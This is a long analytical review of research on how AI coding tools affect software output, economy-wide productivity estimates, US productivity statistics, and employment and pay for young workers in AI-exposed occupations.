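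The paper's estimate for real projects gives the output of the previous stage a weight of 0.75 instead of 0.5. This raises the most a single stage's output can rise to 59%, but the gain has to pass through five stages between lines of code and releases. In the model, autocomplete's 228% more code leads to about 9% more releases, close to the measured 10%, and no amount of extra code could raise releases by even 10%. Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, so if the model is right, they must also help with later steps. The agents' effects on files, commits and pull requests are larger than the model predicts from code alone, which also suggests that they help with later steps.

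The 0.25 figure is still a weak estimate. Demirer and colleagues fitted two numbers, the weight and the elasticity, to five results for autocomplete, and they caution that this does not identify the true production function. The same two numbers also fit the results for Docker moderately well. Given the 183% increase in lines of code for Docker, the fitted model predicts 29% more commits and 9% more releases, and the measured increases were 23% and 12%. Perhaps software work has the same bottlenecks whatever speeds up the coding. But the pattern may also come from the units, since it is much easier to double a project's lines of code than its number of releases.

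### A company that ordered a doubling

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's internal records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

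Large-scale gaming is unlikely, although a public target gives people a reason to split up their changes. The typical pull request almost doubled in size, from 35 changed lines to 61, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because AI tends to write longer code. New features also grew faster than pull requests in general, and extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

It is less clear how much of the doubling AI caused. He and colleagues compared how each developer changed after adopting AI with how coworkers changed over the same months, and estimated a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026 and could have come from better models, automated review or something unrelated to AI. The gain was 44% in code repositories created since 2022, but only 12%, and not statistically significant, in older ones. The company put no limit on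 AI spending, so He and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for the industry.

Review came under strain, as the weak-link account predicts. Pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company responded by automating more of the reviews. The share of pull requests that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68% and the share that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%.

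Quality showed no clear sign of a sudden drop. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change stayed flat or fell slightly, though the number of reversals rose because there were so many more pull requests. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same repository. But bug fixes per developer rose to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier number, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, and He and colleagues can't tell whether the fixes repaired old faults or new ones in AI-written code. These measures also miss slower damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands any more.

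The company's experience shows that a firm can decide to do less human review. But a completed pull request is still an intermediate product. He and colleagues had no data on what customers received or paid for, and they say their checks do not show the value of the added code.

### Quality and maintenance

If AI-written code is harder to maintain, programmers will have to spend more time later on some of today's extra output. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared 518 open-source projects that began accepting pull requests from AI agents with similar projects that had not. Warnings from software that scans code for likely faults rose by about 18%. A standard measure of how hard code is to follow rose by 35% in projects that had not visibly used AI before and by 43% in those that had.

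The speed gains were less reliable. Projects new to AI made 36% more commits, but those that already used an AI code editor made only 3% more, and by six months after adoption their output had dropped below its expected level. Their code therefore became more complex with no lasting gain in speed. However, in some of these projects complexity was already unusually high two months before they adopted their first agent, so agents may not have caused all of the increase, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge.

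Other evidence on quality is mixed. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed merged changes in popular projects for 90 days and found that code from agents needed no more follow-up work per line than human code. The differences between agents were larger than the difference between agents and people. Compared with human code, the odds of a reversal were half as high for the best agent and 31% higher for the worst. People may have given agents the easier, better-defined tasks.

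*Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (2026) found that coding agents failed more often when building on another agent's work than when building on a person's. The usual measures of maintainability did not explain the difference well. The clearest warning sign was that the earlier agent's code behaved slightly differently from the human version, which a scan for untidy code could easily miss. The test covered only two successive changes and did not repeat the comparison with human programmers making the second one.

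### A delay or a lasting limit?

Demirer thinks the gap between code and releases reflects ways of working that predate AI. Eastwood reports in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that Demirer recommends smaller teams and moving people to the late stages where work piles up. Demirer and colleagues compare AI to the computers that firms bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which brought benefits only after the firms reorganised and their staff learned new skills.

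Others doubt that writing code was ever the main obstacle. An article from the technology publisher O'Reilly argues that product decisions, design reviews, testing, legal compliance and release procedures limit how quickly software is finished, so faster coding only adds to the queue of half-finished work. The blog post *Let’s talk about LLMs* applies an older argument from Fred Brooks's essay *No Silver Bullet*. Brooks separated the difficulty of deciding what a program should do from the difficulty of expressing it in code, which he called accidental. Removing the accidental part would make programmers ten times as productive if it were 90% of the work, twice as productive if it were half, and 43% more productive if it were 30%. The post suggests that in many mature fields, removing what remains of it would probably not even double productivity.

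Brooks's arithmetic assumes that people spend all the time they save on the remaining work, so it gives the most a team could gain after reorganising. The two readings are therefore compatible. If coding took half of a team's time, the team might release 20% more today and eventually twice as much, but not ten times as much unless AI takes over other steps.

If the gap is mostly a delay, releases should keep rising for years after a firm adopts agents, even if the models don't improve, and firms that move people into reviewing and testing should pull ahead. The evidence conflicts. At the company that ordered a doubling, developers gained about 12% when they first used AI, and their gain grew as they used it more. But Demirer and colleagues found that among the earliest users of Claude Code, the gain in commits held steady or shrank for months, then jumped when Anthropic released a better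 model. At the company that ordered a doubling, He and colleagues saw no such jump for AI users, but by then so few developers there worked without AI that the researchers could easily have missed one.

If the limit lasts, releases should level off while the amount of code keeps growing. Firms would then have little reason to pay for more code, and might use AI to produce roughly the same software with fewer programmers. The people who review code and decide what to build would become the scarce input. If markets are competitive and the elasticity is as low as 0.25, their share of software income would rise as code became more abundant, which is the opposite of what people usually fear from automation.

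That advantage would disappear if AI also took over the later steps. Automated review at He and colleagues' company is an early example, and agents already enter the process at later stages than autocomplete did. But tests can miss errors. *The Customer Is the Builder* cites a physicist supervising an agent who caught an invalid calculation in code that had passed all its numerical tests. How far firms can cut human review will depend on how often such errors get through, and He and colleagues could check only two weeks of bug fixes, which is too short a period to show this.

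## How much could AI add to the productivity of the whole economy?

Published estimates of how much AI could raise output per hour after ten years of use range from about 1% to about 20%. They differ mainly because researchers disagree about how much AI saves on each task it helps with. US productivity has grown at a healthy rate since 2022, but most attempts to measure AI's contribution to that growth have found it to be small.

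### From one task to the whole economy

Most of these estimates rely on a result that the economist Charles Hulten proved in 1978. For a small improvement in a competitive economy, Hulten's theorem gives the gain in total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital:

productivity gain ≈ affected tasks' share of all costs × average cost saving

Suppose an economy produces $100 of output and spends $2 of it on programmers' pay. If AI tools cut the cost of their work by a quarter, they free 50 cents' worth of labour, which can produce 50 cents' worth of something else, raising output by 0.5%. The theorem doesn't depend on where the programmers go, because in a competitive economy labour is worth about the same at the margin wherever firms use it.

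The 2% is realistic, since the spending on coding work that Daniotti et al. estimated comes to between 2% and 3% of US output. The saving of a quarter is harder to defend, because it has to be what remains after paying for the AI and any extra checking. If agents let programmers publish 20% more releases for the same money, as in Demirer et al.'s data, the cost per release falls by 17% and the economy gains 0.33%.

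This gain happens once. If firms take ten years to adopt the tools, growth is 0.05 percentage points a year higher during those years and then goes back to its old rate. Even free programming would save only the $2, unless firms started using far more of it.

### What the calculation leaves out

Higher productivity makes new equipment more profitable, so firms invest more. If capital grows in line with output, the eventual gain in output per hour is the gain in total factor productivity divided by labour's share. With a labour share of 60%, the 0.5% becomes about 0.8%. Readers who confuse the two measures can therefore think one estimate is two-thirds larger than another when the two estimates agree.

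The theorem also covers only savings on existing tasks, so it leaves out new products such as a drug for a previously untreatable disease. It leaves out faster research too, which could matter more than any saving on office work because each year's discoveries add to the last year's.

Weak links have the opposite effect. How easily firms can substitute one task for others matters little when the cost of that task falls slightly, but it matters a great deal when the cost falls to a fifth of what it was, and a formula for small changes can't account for that.

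### The main estimates

The best-known low estimate comes from *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), first circulated in 2024. The paper takes about 20% of tasks to be exposed to AI and assumes that firms will find it profitable to use AI for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Acemoglu explained in Fortune (2024) that multiplying this by an average saving of about 14% gives a total gain of only 0.66% over the decade. The 23% came from research on computer vision, which is a weak basis for predicting the use of language models, and the 14% came from trials of early tools.

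The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a group at the University of Pennsylvania that analyses fiscal policy, estimated in 2025 that AI would raise productivity and output by 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, was more optimistic in 2024, expecting AI to add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, or 0.4 to 0.9 points a year to growth in output per hour.

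In November 2025 Anthropic published a much higher estimate, that existing models would add 1.8 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour for ten years if everyone adopted them by the end of that time. The estimate is based on 100,000 conversations with its model Claude. Claude estimated how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. By its estimates, the tasks would have taken 1.4 hours on average, and AI cut that by about 80%. Anthropic then matched the conversations to a US government list of the tasks in each occupation, had Claude estimate how much of their time workers spend on each task, and weighted the occupations by their total pay. It assumed no gain on tasks that did not appear in the conversations.

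Two months later Anthropic lowered the figure. Its January 2026 report found that Claude failed more often on longer tasks. According to The Decoder, Claude's success rate fell to 50% for tasks of about 3.5 hours in automated use, but only at around 19 hours in ordinary conversations, where people could correct the model. Counting the failures reduced the estimate to between 1.0 and 1.2 points a year, and allowing for bottlenecks reduced it further.

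| Estimate | Extra growth in output per hour, points a year | Gain after ten years | What drives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, 2024 | 0.1 | 1% | AI affects 4.6% of tasks and saves 14% on each |
| Penn Wharton Budget Model, 2025 | 0.15 | 1.5% | Slow adoption, with most of the gain after 2035 |
| OECD, 2024 | 0.4 to 0.9 | 4% to 9% | Several assumptions about adoption and what AI can do |
| Anthropic, January 2026 | 1.0 to 1.2 | 10% to 13% | As in the row below, minus failed tasks |
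| Anthropic, November 2025 | 1.8 | 20% | AI saves 80% of the time on each task, and everyone uses it within ten years |

(Acemoglu's figure is converted from total factor productivity with a labour share of 60%.)

Every row describes models that are now at least a year old. Anthropic has an obvious interest in a high figure, though it lowered its estimate and published the reasons.

### Which assumption matters most

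Acemoglu and Anthropic used the same theorem, so one can work out where they part. In terms of total factor productivity, Anthropic's first estimate comes to about 11% over the decade, roughly 17 times Acemoglu's 0.66%. Anthropic's method treats an 80% time saving as a fivefold speedup and takes its natural logarithm, which is 1.61. Dividing the total gain of 18% by 1.61 implies that AI helps with about 11% of all paid work. That is 2.4 times Acemoglu's 4.6%. The remaining factor of about seven comes from the saving per task. (This is rough, because the 80% is an average over conversations and not over the economy's work.)

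The 80% is also the number with the weakest support. Anthropic tested Claude's time estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded durations. Claude's estimates had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the true times, against 0.50 for the developers' own, so Claude's are informative but noisy. They also can't include the time people spend checking or rewriting the answer after they close the chat. And people mostly bring Claude the tasks they think it will do well, while the calculation applies the saving to every instance of those tasks.

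Anthropic acknowledges these problems and notes that randomised trials usually found smaller savings, such as 56%, 40%, 26% and 14%, and that one found a loss. If the saving were 26% instead of 80%, Anthropic's estimate would drop from 1.8 points a year to about 0.3, below the OECD's range. Those trials mostly tested older models, so 26% may well be too low for current ones.

Taking the logarithm also has a large effect, because it assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. This means that when a task gets cheaper, firms use enough extra of it to keep their spending on it the same. If firms instead need every task in fixed proportions, saving 80% of the time on 11% of the work frees 8.8% of all hours, and output per hour rises by just under 10%, or 0.9 points a year. The gain is about 13%, or 1.3 points a year, with an elasticity of 0.5, and about 11% with the elasticity of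 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software. Difficulty substituting between tasks could therefore reduce Anthropic's first estimate by between a third and a half, even if the 80% figure is right.

The speed of adoption mostly affects when the gain arrives. If firms take 20 years instead of ten, the yearly contribution halves but the final level of output is the same. Ten years for universal adoption would be quick. Baily, Byrne and colleagues expect generative AI to raise the level of productivity, but they note that economies have usually taken a long time to absorb revolutionary technologies. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a review by Federal Reserve Board staff (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), reports that most US firms were using AI lightly or not at all in mid-2026.

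But Anthropic also assumed that neither the models nor people's skill with them would improve for a decade, and both already have. In its March 2026 report, it found that experienced users bring Claude more valuable tasks and get successful answers more often. Better models should raise both the share of tasks affected and the saving on each, so a low estimate from 2024 now seems more out of date than a high one.

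In the long run, AI could add more to productivity by speeding up research than by making existing tasks more efficient. If total factor productivity normally grows by 1% a year and AI made research 50% more productive, growth would rise to 1.5%. After ten years the economy would have gained an extra 5%, more than seven times Acemoglu's total, and the gain would keep growing. A saving on existing tasks stops adding to growth once every firm has made it.

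There are already signs that AI is speeding up research. Carollo and colleagues cite the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, and AI's use in studying proteins and in AI research itself. EconoTimes' *Fed chair says super intelligence could reshape growth and jobs* reports that the chair of the Federal Reserve made a similar point in November, saying that electricity and the combustion engine led to decades of inventions but didn't automate the creation of ideas.

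The chair also gave the main reason for caution, which is that US research effort has risen more than 20-fold since the 1930s while research productivity has fallen by even more. A 50% improvement would make up for only a small part of that fall. Research has weak links too. An AI model may finish a proof in a day, but a new drug still has to go through patient trials, and a new kind of battery still needs a factory. The saving per task therefore probably matters most over the next ten years, and the effect on research probably matters most over 30, though nobody has a good estimate of that effect.

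### The recent US figures

US businesses outside farming produced 2.1% more per hour in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. In the third quarter alone, productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6% (Newsroom America, *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026*, 2026), compared with the 2.8% forecasters had expected (24/7 Wall St., *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts*, 2026).

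An annual rate is how much productivity would grow if the quarter's pace lasted a year. Productivity actually rose about 0.9% during the quarter, more than 40% of the growth for the whole year. In the other three quarters it grew at an annual rate of about 1.6%, so the 3.6% is not yet a trend. In manufacturing, the third-quarter rate was only 0.3%.

Productivity growth has clearly improved over a longer period, from 1.3% a year between 2013 and 2019 to 2.4% a year since 2022, according to *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* by CSIS, a think tank in Washington. CSIS doubts that new technology explains the difference. Growth has also slowed since 2024, while firms were adopting better models.

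Productivity is output divided by hours worked, and statisticians estimate the two separately. An error of 0.25% in either can change a quarter's annualized growth rate by a full percentage point. In November the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its productivity figures back to 2021, and it will probably revise its third-quarter figure of 3.6% too. Since that figure was published, the Bureau of Economic Analysis has raised its estimate of economic growth in that quarter by 0.9 points. Unless the estimate of hours also rises, the estimate of productivity growth will rise by about a point.

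A large upward revision to national productivity data in early 2026 changed some economists' minds about AI. Alex Imas had written that the gains seen in individual firms weren't yet visible in national data. After the revision, he added to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the new figures showed signs of them. That may be right, but a revision shows only that output was higher or hours were lower than statisticians had thought. It doesn't show whether AI was the cause.

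Output per hour also rises when firms meet extra demand without recruiting. Suppose the furniture maker's ten employees are idle for part of the day. If orders rise 5% and the owner hires nobody, productivity rises 5% with no new technology. Some of that gain disappears when the owner eventually hires an eleventh worker. In Marketplace's *Labor productivity should show growth this week* (2026), Matthew Martin of Oxford Economics said that hiring had been weak that year and growth in total hours had slowed, which he linked to slow growth in the labour force. One can't simply subtract the effect of weak hiring, though, because AI may be causing some firms to delay recruitment.

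AI-related activity may account for about a third of US economic growth, according to PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026). This figure reflects investment spending. It is compatible with AI having saved nobody any time, because building a data centre counts as output whether or not its computers ever prove useful.

The boom can still raise average productivity. Suppose an average hour of work produces $80 and an hour in chip design or cloud computing produces $300. Moving just 0.1% of all hours into those industries raises the average by nearly 0.3%, even though nobody has become better at their job. More equipment per worker also raises output per hour. These gains come from making and buying AI equipment, while the estimates in the table cover gains from using AI.

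### Looking for AI in the data

Total factor productivity is a closer measure of what Hulten's theorem predicts than output per hour, because it accounts for the extra equipment. Axios' *Productivity is booming — but AI may not be the reason* (2026) reports an analysis by the economist Ernie Tedeschi, who found that output per hour rose 2.5% over a year, compared with an average of 1.6% over the past two decades, while total factor productivity was little changed. He attributes the higher output to firms using their existing capital more heavily. Federal Reserve research similarly attributes much of the improvement to investment and to heavier use of equipment and labour, according to International Business Times' *America's Productivity Is Growing At Its Fastest Pace In Decades* (2026).

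If AI is behind the improvement, productivity should have picked up most in the industries that use AI most. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, compares industries and finds that those that had adopted more AI had faster productivity growth. But a small group of industries produced most of the national gain, and AI adoption explained little of the change in each industry's contribution.

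Comparing growth rates alone can also mislead, because industries that readily adopt new technology tend to grow faster anyway. Tedeschi found that industries with high AI use were already growing faster before the pandemic. To account for this, the research group EIG measured how much each sector's growth had changed. Growth picked up more in sectors with more AI users, but there were so few sectors that the relationship could easily be due to chance.

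AI's effect on productivity is most likely to show up in the information sector, which includes software and publishing. Since generative AI arrived, the sector's productivity has grown much faster than usual and much faster than the whole economy's, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). This fits the evidence that programmers gained early from AI. But the sector is too small to explain much of national productivity growth. If a sector produces 6% of output and its productivity growth rises by five percentage points, it adds 0.3 points to national growth. Some of the information sector's faster growth may also come from selling AI services to other sectors.

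National accounts have no separate line for AI, so government statisticians have to estimate its effect indirectly too. *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) finds in its main model that AI raises productivity and reduces the inputs an industry needs, though an alternative model qualifies that result. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) reports that executives increasingly mention AI when they discuss productivity with investors, but they have good reason to do so whether or not it has saved their companies money.

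Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist who has long studied computers and productivity, is more confident. He argues that firms spent years investing in work that statistics miss, such as retraining staff and rebuilding their processes, and that the 2025 data show them entering a "harvest phase". If the furniture maker's staff spend 5% of their hours learning to use AI, measured productivity falls by 5% at first, recovers when the training ends, and rises further if the training worked. *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, from the newsletter geekway, quotes this argument and a different one from the economist Daniel Rock. Rock expects Brynjolfsson to be proved right, but thinks the AI now affecting the statistics is the machine learning of the 2010s, and that generative AI is still too new to show up.

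Brynjolfsson's argument is hard to test because it can explain both weak productivity, while firms are investing in AI, and strong productivity, once they benefit from that investment. But it predicts that productivity growth should stay high or rise as more firms begin to benefit. So far, growth has fallen from 2.3% in 2025 to 2.1% in the latest year, though the coming revision may reverse that.

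Carollo and colleagues conclude that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup mostly began before generative AI spread. They expect large and lasting effects later. They finished most of their analysis in June, before the strong third quarter. The Fed chair likewise sees reasonably strong growth but no lasting upward shift in the trend.

These findings rule out very little. Acemoglu's estimate of 0.1 percentage points a year is too small to detect in data that statisticians revise by several times as much. If AI were already adding the 1.8 points a year that Anthropic estimates, productivity would have grown by only 0.3% over the past year without it, far below the 1.3% of the 2010s. That is hard to believe, but it doesn't refute Anthropic's estimate, which assumes universal adoption after ten years, and most firms have barely started. An extra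 point of growth lasting three or four years, in total factor productivity as well as output per hour, would be much harder to attribute to hiring or data centres.

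## Who gets the gain: workers, employers, customers or AI suppliers?

Workers who use AI don't yet seem to earn much more for it, and employers are hiring fewer young people in the occupations where AI can help most. It is less clear whether owners have gained at workers' expense, because only a few studies measure labour's share in the places that use or develop AI, and they disagree about whether it fell.

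### One programmer's extra output

Suppose a programmer costs her employer $200,000 a year and writes software worth the same amount. A $10,000 AI tool makes her 30% more productive, so her work is now worth $260,000. The tool's supplier gets $10,000 of the extra $60,000, and who gets the other $50,000 depends on competition.

If good programmers are scarce and the tool works equally well at any firm, another employer would pay up to $250,000 for her. She can use that offer to claim the whole $50,000.

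She has no such offer if there are few other employers, or if many other programmers could do as well with the same tool. If her employer also has few rivals for its customers, it can leave her pay and its prices unchanged and keep the $50,000 as profit.

If rival software firms buy the tool too, they will undercut one another until prices only just cover costs. The price of the software then falls 19%, from $260,000 to $210,000, and customers get the $50,000 saving.

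Labour's share falls a lot only when the employer keeps the gain. If we ignore the firm's other costs, the programmer's pay starts at 100% of what customers spend on her work. It falls to 96% if she gets the gain, 95% if customers do and 77% if her employer does. The first firm to adopt a tool will often keep the gain for a while, then lose it to customers as rivals catch up. A supplier without rivals could take nearly all of the gain by charging almost $60,000 for the tool.

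### Cheaper software and the number of programmers

Whether cheaper code means more or fewer programmers depends on the price elasticity of demand, or how strongly customers respond to prices. At an elasticity of 2, a 1% price cut raises sales by about 2%. Suppose the industry employs 100 programmers, competition cuts prices by 19%, and each programmer's pay stays at $200,000.

| Price elasticity of demand | Software sold | Programmers needed |
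|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +11% | 86 |
| 1 | +24% | 95 |
| 2 | +53% | 118 |

Programmer employment grows only if the price elasticity of demand for software is above about 1.2. At an elasticity of exactly 1, customers spend as much on software as before, but some of that money now pays for the AI tool instead of programmers.

If prices don't fall, customers have no reason to buy more, and 77 programmers can do the work of 100. The other 23 then look for jobs, which makes it harder for those who stayed to keep any raise.

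There is little evidence on how strongly demand for software responds to price. The number of new iPhone apps doubled in a year while downloads rose only 2%, but many apps were already free, so these figures are weak evidence of the effect of price. If the large rewrites at Bun and GitHub would have been too expensive without AI, they suggest a stronger response, at least among businesses.

### Fewer young workers in exposed occupations

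The most discussed evidence on jobs is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million US employees a month. It sorts occupations into fifths by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment of this age group in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the rest.

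The shortfall was 15% in July 2025, so it is still growing. Older workers had no comparable shortfall, and total employment in the most exposed fifth grew by 4%, compared with 6% for the whole sample. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people tend to hand whole tasks to the AI model Claude rather than work through them with it.

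Brynjolfsson and colleagues call these descriptive facts. Exposure measures what AI could do in an occupation, not whether a firm uses it, so anything else that hurt the most exposed occupations after 2022 can look like an effect of AI.

Higher interest rates are the best-known alternative explanation for the fall in hiring. The Federal Reserve raised rates by more than five percentage points between March 2022 and the summer of 2023. Iscenko and Curto Millet, two economists at Google, point out in *Looking for the Ladder* (2026) that newcomers usually suffer most when hiring slows. According to SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, two papers found that hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall after the Federal Reserve began raising rates but before ChatGPT appeared. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues add extra controls, the decline they find isn't notable until 2024.

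Interest rates explain the gap's later widening poorly, because it continued after rates had peaked and started to fall. Controlling for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates also barely changes the estimate, but this is a weak test because the sensitivity measure predates 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries.

Over-hiring during the pandemic explains part of the decline. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had risen about 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level, relative to the least exposed occupations. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic rise, but the other 17 came after November 2022, when a return to normal should already have been over.

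A change in tax law made programmers more expensive at about the same time. From 2022, US firms could no longer deduct the cost of developing software in the year they paid for it. But the gap is about the same without computer occupations and only slightly smaller without technology firms. Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic work in 2025, and the gap kept growing. So the tax change doesn't explain the gap for exposed occupations in general, but it may still explain it for programmers, because the main check leaves them out.

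Remote work is a plausible alternative explanation for the fall in junior hiring, because jobs that people can do from home are often also jobs that AI can help with, and beginners are harder to train at a distance. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) study 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They find that the link between AI exposure and junior hiring weakens considerably once they account for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring. They attribute the different results to the data, since Lambert and Schindler rely on online profiles and advertisements.

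Controlling for education changes the estimate most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare only occupations with similar proportions of graduates, the decline in the most exposed fifth relative to the least exposed fifth shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9. The smaller figure is right if something other than AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, hurt young graduates. But if AI is good at what people learn at university, the control removes part of AI's effect and the larger figure is closer to the truth.

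The payroll sample also shows a much bigger decline than a national survey does. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was 13 percentage points in the payroll data and only 2 in the American Community Survey, where it could be due to chance. The payroll sample contains too many large firms and exposed occupations to represent the country. AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people since 2024, but 19% looks too high as a national estimate of that effect.

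### Programmers' jobs and pay

The 2025 version of the payroll study found that employment of software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by almost 20% from its peak in late 2022. The 2026 update found that the younger developers' base pay grew somewhat faster than older developers' after ChatGPT's release, though the difference later shrank.

A rise in average pay doesn't have to mean anyone got a raise. Suppose a firm has two young developers on $80,000 and two on $120,000. If one of the lower-paid developers leaves and the firm doesn't replace her, average pay rises from $100,000 to about $107,000. Base pay also omits bonuses and company shares, so the payroll records could miss a large part of any change in what programmers earn.

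Senior developers may also be benefiting more from the tools. *Task Efficiency and Signaling in the Age of GenAI* (Ye, 2025) studies developers on open-source projects run by US public companies after GitHub launched Copilot in June 2022. Among those whose programming languages suited Copilot, senior developers' coding activity rose about 9% more than juniors', the opposite of the pattern in the company trials of Copilot.

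Ye argues that AI makes competent code a poor sign of ability, so juniors have to impress employers in other ways. Juniors exposed to AI switched to more creative projects and were 1.4 percentage points more likely to change employers in a given quarter. Those who had done innovative work tended to move up, while those who had mostly written code tended to move down.

Investors seem to have expected shareholders to keep some of the benefit. After Copilot's launch, share prices did best at exposed firms that spent relatively little on research and had many senior developers. Those firms had the most to gain from doing the same kind of work faster.

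### What happens at firms that use AI

If firms were replacing junior workers with AI, junior jobs should disappear fastest at the firms that use it. To check this in Denmark, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces about chatbots. The workers were in 11 AI-exposed occupations, including software development. The researchers linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, and compared users with non-users before and after ChatGPT's release.

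By December 2024, using a chatbot had made no measurable difference to earnings or hours, and the margin of error excludes average effects larger than 2%. This was true even of people who used chatbots daily and reported large productivity gains. Most users (85%) said they spent the saved time on other tasks at work. If those savings were real, employers or customers got most of the benefit.

Employment of young workers in exposed occupations also fell in Denmark, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use did not account for the decline. Wage bills and hiring of young people changed no differently there than at other workplaces. This is the best evidence against the idea that AI had replaced large numbers of junior workers by 2024.

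This evidence is weaker than the narrow margins suggest. About 40% of workers had used chatbots even where employers did nothing to promote them, so the comparison is between more use and less, rather than between use and none. Firms might also have stopped recruiting juniors because they expected AI to do the work soon, whether or not they had adopted it yet. The data also end before coding agents spread.

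The economists Makridis and Johnston object that collective bargaining covers about 82% of Danish workers, compared with about 12% of Americans, so Danish pay may respond slowly. Humlum and Vestergaard reply that most people in the 11 occupations they studied negotiate with their employer every year. They found no significant effect in any of these occupations, including those where pay is flexible. Some users benefited by moving to better-paid occupations where chatbots are more useful. Their earnings grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers', but too few moved to affect the average.

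American firms that spend heavily on AI have hired more people. *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) matched 21,559 firms' payments for AI with data on their staff. Employment at the biggest spenders grew by roughly 10% after adoption, and entry-level employment grew by 12%. Firms that spent little showed no significant change. Adoption may not have caused the growth, because successful firms may buy more of everything, including AI.

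Even if it did, total employment could still fall if competitors cut jobs, as the rivals of France's robot buyers did.

### Do exposed workers earn less?

Studies of pay disagree more than studies of jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues find little difference in base pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) finds a clear loss of pay in industries that depend on office work, such as finance and information.

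By 2025, median hourly pay in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 4.9% relative to the least exposed occupations in the same industry. By 2026, on the same comparison, pay in job advertisements had fallen by 8.7% and starting pay by 10.8%. Pay fell most in junior positions, whatever the worker's age, and did not fall measurably in senior ones. There was no detectable change in employment. Because these declines are relative, pay in exposed occupations may have risen more slowly rather than dropped.

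Azar and colleagues think employers have gained bargaining power. People in exposed occupations became 29% less likely to move straight to another job, and whether they left depended less on what their employer paid. In the programmer example, this is the case where the employer can keep the $50,000 because the programmer has no better offer.

The two studies conflict most directly on starting pay. In the payroll data, young recruits' starting pay shows no obvious relationship with exposure to AI. Those records show what employers actually paid, whereas Azar and colleagues' starting pay is partly estimated from job advertisements, visa applications and pay that people reported online, so the 10.8% figure deserves less confidence. The 4.9% figure comes from an official survey and is harder to dismiss.

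### Between workers, or between workers and owners?

None of these results by itself shows a shift from labour to capital. If a firm hires fewer juniors and spends the savings on raises for its senior staff, labour's share doesn't change, but it falls if the firm keeps the savings as profit.

The decline in youth employment is also too small to have much effect on the split of national income between workers and owners. The 19% shortfall amounts to about 12 jobs for every 100 young workers in the payroll sample in November 2022. Since 22- to 25-year-olds hold less than a tenth of the sample's jobs and usually earn less than average, the missing jobs probably account for less than 1% of all pay. Even if AI caused the entire shortfall, output stayed the same and owners kept all the saved pay, labour's share would fall by about half a percentage point at most.

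To learn how AI affects the split between labour and capital, researchers have to measure pay and output together. *AI, Output, and Employment* (Johnston and Makridis, 2026) does this with records covering nearly all US employers. It calculates each industry's exposure to AI in each state from the jobs people did there before the pandemic. Exposure can differ between states within the same industry because, for example, oil companies in Texas employ a different mix of programmers and other staff from those in Oklahoma.

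In an article about their study, the researchers report that an industry one standard deviation more exposed (a typical difference between industries) produced 10% more by 2024, employed 3.9% more people and paid 4.8% more in total wages. If workers started with 60% of output, they received about $2.90 of every extra $10 (0.6 × 4.8). The article says that labour's share fell by five percentage points, but from that starting point it would have fallen to about 57% (60 × 1.048 ÷ 1.10), a drop of about 5%, or three percentage points.

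The result depends on the output figure, which is 7% in the working paper's abstract. Using 7%, if total pay still rose 4.8%, workers got about 41 cents of each extra dollar instead of 29, and their share fell to about 59%.

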